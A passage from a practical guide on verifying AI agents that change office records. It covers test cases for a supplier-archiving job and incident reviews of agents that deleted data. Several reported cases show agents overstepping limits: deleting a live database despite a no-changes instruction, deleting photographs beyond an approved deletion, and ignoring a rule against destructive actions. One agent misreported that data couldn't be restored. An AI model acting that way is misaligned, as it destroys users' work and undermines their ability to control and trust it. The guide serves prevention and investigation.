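| Suppliers with any other change | 0 |
| People who received the email | 11 |

The table compares the names as well as the total, because the total would still be 155 if the agent had archived one supplier by mistake and missed another it should have archived. The comparison will also show any edits a colleague has made to the records in the meantime, and the register's history may show who made them.

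A random sample can detect widespread damage but will probably miss a single mistake. The agent should have left 1,045 suppliers unchanged. If it changed 5% of them, a random sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one. If it changed only one, the chance is about 3%. The full comparison is therefore the main check, and the sample is used to check anything the export doesn't include.

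None of these steps would reveal that the agent had opened bank details, because reading a record doesn't change it. The officer would need the system's own access log to check for that.

The comparison also can't reveal a mistake in the approved list. To find one, the officer needs cases where a wrong rule and the right rule give different results.

| Test supplier | Right result | Mistake it would reveal |
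| --- | --- | --- |
| The emergency repair firm, with a contract but no recent orders | Left active | The agent ignores contracts |
| A firm registered last week, with no orders | Left active | The agent treats new firms as inactive |
| A supplier whose only recent order was on the cutoff date | The officer has to decide | Nobody settled whether "since" includes that day |
| Two firms with nearly the same name, one of them in use | Only the unused one archived | The agent matches names instead of supplier numbers |
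| A supplier whose contract record won't open | Left active and reported | The agent treats a failed check as "no contract" |

The officer should write down the correct results before running the test, since a wrong but plausible result is easy to accept afterwards. A colleague from another department could do the same separately. If their answers differ, the instructions probably need another sentence.

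### When a saved agent changes

The test suppliers are most useful for a saved agent, because the officer can run the agent on them again. They belong in a copy of the register, where a mistake can't block a real order. Results can vary between runs, so running the test three times is better than running it once.

The officer should repeat the tests after any change to the agent's instructions, model, tools or permissions, or to the layout of the register. Even a correction can introduce a new mistake. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment in which people built a spreadsheet and then changed some of its inputs. While making those changes, the participants corrected 39% of the mechanical errors and 30% of the logic and omission errors, but they made so many new errors that the total rose.

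The company that provides the AI software may replace the model without the officer's involvement, and Yang and colleagues found that updates can make a model worse at meeting requirements that nobody wrote down. If the company doesn't announce such changes, the officer could run the test suppliers before each month's job, which takes only a few minutes once the cases exist.

### Rules for tools that staff build

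Most organisations have relied on the people who build spreadsheets to check them. Panko's 2000 review found few controls, most of them informal. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives and senior staff. Almost all said that errors were common, and most could describe errors that had led directly to losses or bad decisions.

*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) proposes stricter checks for spreadsheets behind the financial reports that companies produce under the US law of that name. It recommends that groups inspect every cell, in small sections and over several rounds. In one experiment, students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 different formulas. At that pace, one person would need nearly 19 hours for 500 formulas.

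*Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (2008) describes how UK customs officers reduced the work of checking the spreadsheets that businesses used to calculate taxes and duties. The officers couldn't inspect every spreadsheet, so they assessed the risks first and tested only some in depth.

An office with dozens of saved agents will probably have to do the same. It can't assume that staff will take the most care where the risk is highest. In an audit of 25 spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found that a medical practice's staff rota was nearly perfect, although a mistake in it would have done little harm. A financial firm's spreadsheets for tax liabilities worth billions were hard to understand and prone to errors.

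An office could keep a list of its saved agents, showing each one's owner, the records it can change, its test cases and the date of its last test. An agent that drafts meeting notes might need no more than that. The monthly supplier job can stop colleagues from placing orders, so a second person should compare the records after each run. After any change, the job should stay switched off until it passes its tests.

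## Tracing a loss back to the instruction or step that caused it

Three weeks after the supplier job, a pipe bursts, and a colleague can't order from the emergency repair firm because the register lists it as archived. The purchasing officer could restore the entry in a minute. Adding "be careful with contracts" to the saved instructions may not prevent the next loss, because the officer had already told the agent to keep suppliers with open contracts.

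The same is true of several larger losses reported in 2025 and 2026. In at least four of the seven compared below, the person had reportedly given the agent a relevant limit.

### Finding the first wrong step

The officer can work backwards from the damage as follows.

1. **Stop the agent and save the evidence.** Export the log and the records as they are now, and don't let the agent start repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that wiped a developer's personal folder while trying to undo an error.
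2. **Recover the exact request.** This includes the typed words, saved instructions, notes passed between agents, and any summary that replaced part of the conversation. People tend to remember what they meant, which is often more than they typed. Record the permissions and the model too, because the software may have changed the model. In a case covered by Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an automatic safety feature had switched to Opus 4.8 before the deletion.
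3. **List what the request left open.** Check the action, the object and the environment (a contained test area or a live, shared system), which Ji and colleagues varied in their test. They took these from a US government model for deciding who may do what on a computer system. That model also asks who is acting, which matters for a saved agent that several colleagues can start.
4. **Find the first action that departed from what the person wanted.** It may come well before the action that did the damage.
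5. **Ask what could have stopped it.** The possibilities are writing, asking, approval, hand-off, access and checking.

In the invented hand-off described earlier, the damage happened when an agent archived all 180 suppliers. The first error came earlier, when a sub-agent that couldn't log in to the contracts system reported finding no open contracts.

| Point | Question | Answer in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
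| Writing | Would another sentence have changed the first wrong step? | Probably: "If you can't open the contracts system, stop." |
| Asking | Did the agent have something specific to ask about? | Yes, the failed login |
| Approval | Would the person have seen the mistake in the plan? | Only if the plan showed where each contract status came from |
| Hand-off | Did the limit and the failure both reach the next agent? | No, neither did |
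| Access | Could the software have refused the action? | Yes, if archiving required a recorded contract check |
| Checking | Would a check have found the mistake before it did harm? | Yes, a count would have shown 180 changes instead of 155 |

Several changes could have prevented this loss, so the officer doesn't have to choose one true cause. The officer would do better to choose the change that would also stop a slightly different mistake and that works when nobody is paying attention, which here is probably the recorded contract check.

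The officer can test an explanation by rerunning the job on a copy of the register with the login still broken, first several times with the old instructions, then several times with one change to them. If the old instructions don't reproduce the mistake, a clean run with the new ones proves little.

### Lecture notes deleted during lunch

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote on X on 5 November 2026 that the day before, while he was at lunch, Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. *Καθηγητής βγήκε για διάλειμμα και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη του διέγραψε τις σημειώσεις* (2026), a Greek-language report by Sigmalive, says he had asked Claude to update the page references in old notes. In a screenshot he published, Claude apologised, suggested recovering the files through Dropbox, and told him it hadn't made the updates.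 Baude recovered everything.

The request seems clear enough about what to do, and it didn't ask for anything to be deleted. But the reports don't establish which Claude product he was using or how the deletion happened, so the first wrong step is unknown. The agent might have made new copies and removed the originals too early, or it might have mistaken the files for duplicates. An instruction not to delete anything might have prevented either mistake, but it might not have helped if the agent didn't realise that its command would delete files.

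Reports differ even on what the task was. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, describes it in the headline as renumbering pages, which isn't the same as correcting references to them. Someone investigating their own loss should start from the text they typed rather than a description of it.

The role of access is easier to assess. Baude asked for work on old notes but also lost the syllabus for the current term. If the agent had had access only to a separate copy of the old notes, it could not have deleted the syllabus. Requiring the agent to confirm deletions with him would also have made it wait until he returned from lunch, though he would still have had to read the request carefully.

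### Three explanations for a lost television season

The Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, lost its finished edit weeks before release. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026). The raw footage survived, but the team had to re-edit the whole season. Nobody has reported what the agent's job was.

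The programme director blamed a failed backup system. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

These explanations may all be true. The failed backup explains why the team couldn't restore the edit, but not why it disappeared. "The human factor" could mean a person deleted the files, in which case this wasn't an agent incident. It could also mean somebody gave an agent more access than it needed.

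Without the request or the log, nobody outside the company can trace this loss to its first wrong step, so the case offers no lesson about how to write instructions. It is still a good reason for an office to try restoring a file from its backup before an agent starts work.

### Limits that agents broke

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application by describing it to an agent from Replit. According to his public account, the agent deleted a live database although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. A clearer instruction probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion, and if he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

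In 2026, a user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, reportedly lost family photographs after approving only the deletion of temporary files. If that account is right, the agent did something the user hadn't approved. Reading the approval prompt more carefully wouldn't have revealed this if it mentioned only temporary files.

In April 2026, an AI agent wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, in nine seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, identifies it as the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. During the 30-hour outage, rental companies couldn't see customer records or bookings. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

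Accounts differ on which instruction failed. Ji and colleagues say the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a separate version of a system used for testing, and attribute the loss to an instruction that didn't confine it to that environment. But Mallett reports that the agent had ignored a safeguard against taking destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. In a later statement, the agent wrote that it had deleted the data to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials, and that "you never asked me to delete anything".

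Both accounts may be right, if the instructions lacked one limit and contained another. If the missing limit caused the loss, the instructions should have told the agent to work only in the test version. If the agent ignored a rule it had received, more rules might not have helped. Under either account, the agent could delete the live database and its backups while working on a test task, and removing that access would have prevented the loss.

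### The 48,000 files

The other technical case is the strongest evidence that a careful request isn't enough. A developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analysed historical stock options. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language account, *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well.

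The last job was to rebuild a test copy that the developer called the "mirror". It included 614 Windows folders that were really links to the developer's working files. Such a link opens like an ordinary folder, but its contents are stored somewhere else. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the links as real folders and followed them into the working files.

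The agent deleted about 55,550 files while clearing out the mirror. It was supposed to delete roughly 7,300 of them, but the other 48,218 belonged to the working environment. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the deletion took 103 seconds.

The loss also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores past versions of its files. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. A quick look at the list might have suggested that the files were safe.

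The request specified the action, the object and the limit. The agent apparently broke the limit unknowingly, because it misidentified what it was working on. Another sentence warning it about the links and telling it to remove them without opening them might have worked. But to write that sentence, the developer would have had to know about the links and foresee the mistake, and someone without technical training could hardly be expected to do either.

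An approval prompt might not have helped much either, because "Clear the old mirror" was the right next step and a person could reasonably have agreed to it. But if the agent's account had only been able to read the originals, the deletion would have failed.

This developer worked on a copy, as recommended earlier, but the copy wasn't fully separate from the original. An office worker can partly check for this by changing an unimportant file in the copy and then opening the original file. If the original has changed too, the agent shouldn't start. This tests only the folder that contains the file, so for a large or important collection, an administrator should make the copy and confirm that it contains no links.

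### What recurs

The table also includes Summer Yue's email deletions, which she attributed to the shortening of a long conversation.

| Loss | Relevant limit the person had given | Access limit that might have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baude's notes and syllabus | None reported | Work on a separate copy of the old notes |
| Television season | Unknown | Read-only access to the finished edit, if an agent deleted it |
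| Lemkin's database | No changes without permission | No access to the live database |
| Family photographs | Approval for temporary files only | No access to the photographs |
| PocketOS database | A rule against destructive actions, reportedly | Access to the test version only |
| 48,000 files | Leave the originals alone | Read-only access to the originals |
| Yue's emails | Don't act until told to | No permission to delete |

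Ji and colleagues call underspecified instructions one of the core causes of losses involving several agents, including Replit, Cowork and Cursor. Missing limits seem to be only part of the problem, because Lemkin, Yue and the developer had each told the agent not to do what it did, and PocketOS reportedly had a rule against what its agent did.

The right-hand column is less impressive than it looks because all seven losses were deletions, and blocking an agent from deleting something also prevents accidental deletion. Limits on deletion also have to fit the job. The developer's agent needed permission to delete about 7,300 files from the mirror, so banning deletion everywhere would have stopped legitimate work.

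The harmful action was often a side job, such as clearing out a test copy, fixing a login problem or undoing an earlier error. People writing a request usually think about the result they want, so they may not think to set limits on preparation and repairs. The officer could add, "These limits also apply when you are testing, tidying up or fixing a mistake." Nobody has tested that sentence, and it wouldn't have helped the developer's agent recognise the links.

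Several agents also confused two similar places. The PocketOS agent was supposed to work on a test system but changed the live one, and another agent took a developer's personal folder for a temporary backup. An office has the same problem if "Suppliers", "Suppliers old" and "Suppliers copy" sit side by side.

Watching the agent wouldn't have been much protection. Nobody can read a log and intervene within nine seconds, and even 103 seconds is short for someone who has to notice the problem, understand it and find the stop button.

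Recovery depended mostly on copies outside the agent's reach. Baude had Dropbox, but the developer's file history was damaged along with the files. A backup doesn't explain or prevent the first wrong step, so investigators should consider prevention and recovery separately. Otherwise, they might stop looking for what deleted the edit once the programme director has answered about the backup.

### Who took responsibility

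People drew the line between user, employer and supplier in very different places.

| Case | Who assigned responsibility | Where they put it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Television season | The programme director | The failed backup system |
| Television season | TV4, after its own investigation | "The human factor" |
| PocketOS | Its founder, Jer Crane | The whole industry, for connecting agents to live systems before making that safe |
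| 48,000 files | Reddit users | The developer, for poor working practices and no remote backup |

None of these is an independent finding. TV4 had commissioned the programme, and Crane ran the company that had connected the agent to its systems. The Reddit users weren't there, though their advice to keep a remote backup was sound.

It can also be unclear who the supplier is. The summary above Mallett's article describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but the article itself describes it only as powered by Anthropic's model. The company that supplies a model may not control the harness or its permission checks, so investigators should list the model, the harness and the connected system separately, and name the organisation that controls each.

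An office can divide responsibility by asking who could have changed each step in the procedure. The purchasing officer could have included an instruction about failed logins. Only an administrator could have required a recorded contract check, and only the supplier of the agent software could have ensured that a sub-agent's report always included failed logins. If the office responds to the review only by training the officer to write better instructions, it may never get the two stronger protections.

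### Why an apology isn't a diagnosis

Agents often apologise when people confront them about a loss. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness". Another agent explained wiping a developer's personal folder by saying "Sorry, typo". The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken, in what Crane called a written confession.

An agent's apology can be frank and still not explain what caused the loss. The model writes it from the text it receives and has no separate memory of why it chose an action. If an angry user asks why it ignored a rule, it will probably confess to ignoring the rule, even if the rule was lost in a summary or never reached the agent. The user also can't tell from an admission of "carelessness" which instruction or step to change.

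An agent's apology can still contain useful leads. The PocketOS agent mentioned a credential mismatch, which an investigator could look for in the log. The officer should ask for checkable facts, such as which command ran, when, on which records and with what result, and then compare the answers with logs the agent didn't write. The officer should also verify any statement about whether the data can be restored, as Lemkin's experience shows.

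After deleting the developer's 48,000 files, Claude Code told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something. An early warning like that can prevent further damage even if the agent's explanation turns out to be wrong.

### What incident reports can't measure

Reported incidents are good evidence that something can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does. Baude published his experience as a warning. People whose agents correctly updated some page references had no reason to post about it, and some organisations that lost data probably preferred to keep it private.

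Suppose, for illustration, that the press reports ten losses, one in every hundred that occur, so the true total is 1,000. The same ten reports would be consistent with a loss rate of 1 in 10,000 if people had given agents 10 million comparable jobs, or 1 in 100 if they had given them only 100,000.

Several articles can also repeat one person's account without independently confirming it. The 48,000-file story appears in at least three outlets, but SC Media UK and InternetUA both credit TechRadar, which relied on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

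The pattern of deletions above may partly reflect what gets reported, because journalists favour sudden, visible losses. Deleted lecture notes make a better story than nine suppliers archived because an agent used the wrong cutoff date, although the second kind of mistake may be more common in offices.

Larger collections don't solve this. The AI Incident Database depends on reports that someone chose to make public. Ji and colleagues chose the cases behind their test more systematically, but they wanted to cover different kinds of system administration, so their collection shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also includes a database deletion at the software company GitLab in 2017, long before current agents existed. A fair comparison would require knowing how often people make the same mistakes when they do the work themselves.

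An office can get better figures for its own agents by recording every run, including those that went well and those where somebody caught a mistake in time. Even then, a clean record proves less than people might expect. If an agent has run n times without a loss, and the runs are independent and equally risky, the highest loss rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

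For 36 runs, or three years of the monthly supplier job, this gives about 8%. So even after three years without a loss, the agent could still have a loss rate of roughly one in every twelve or thirteen runs.
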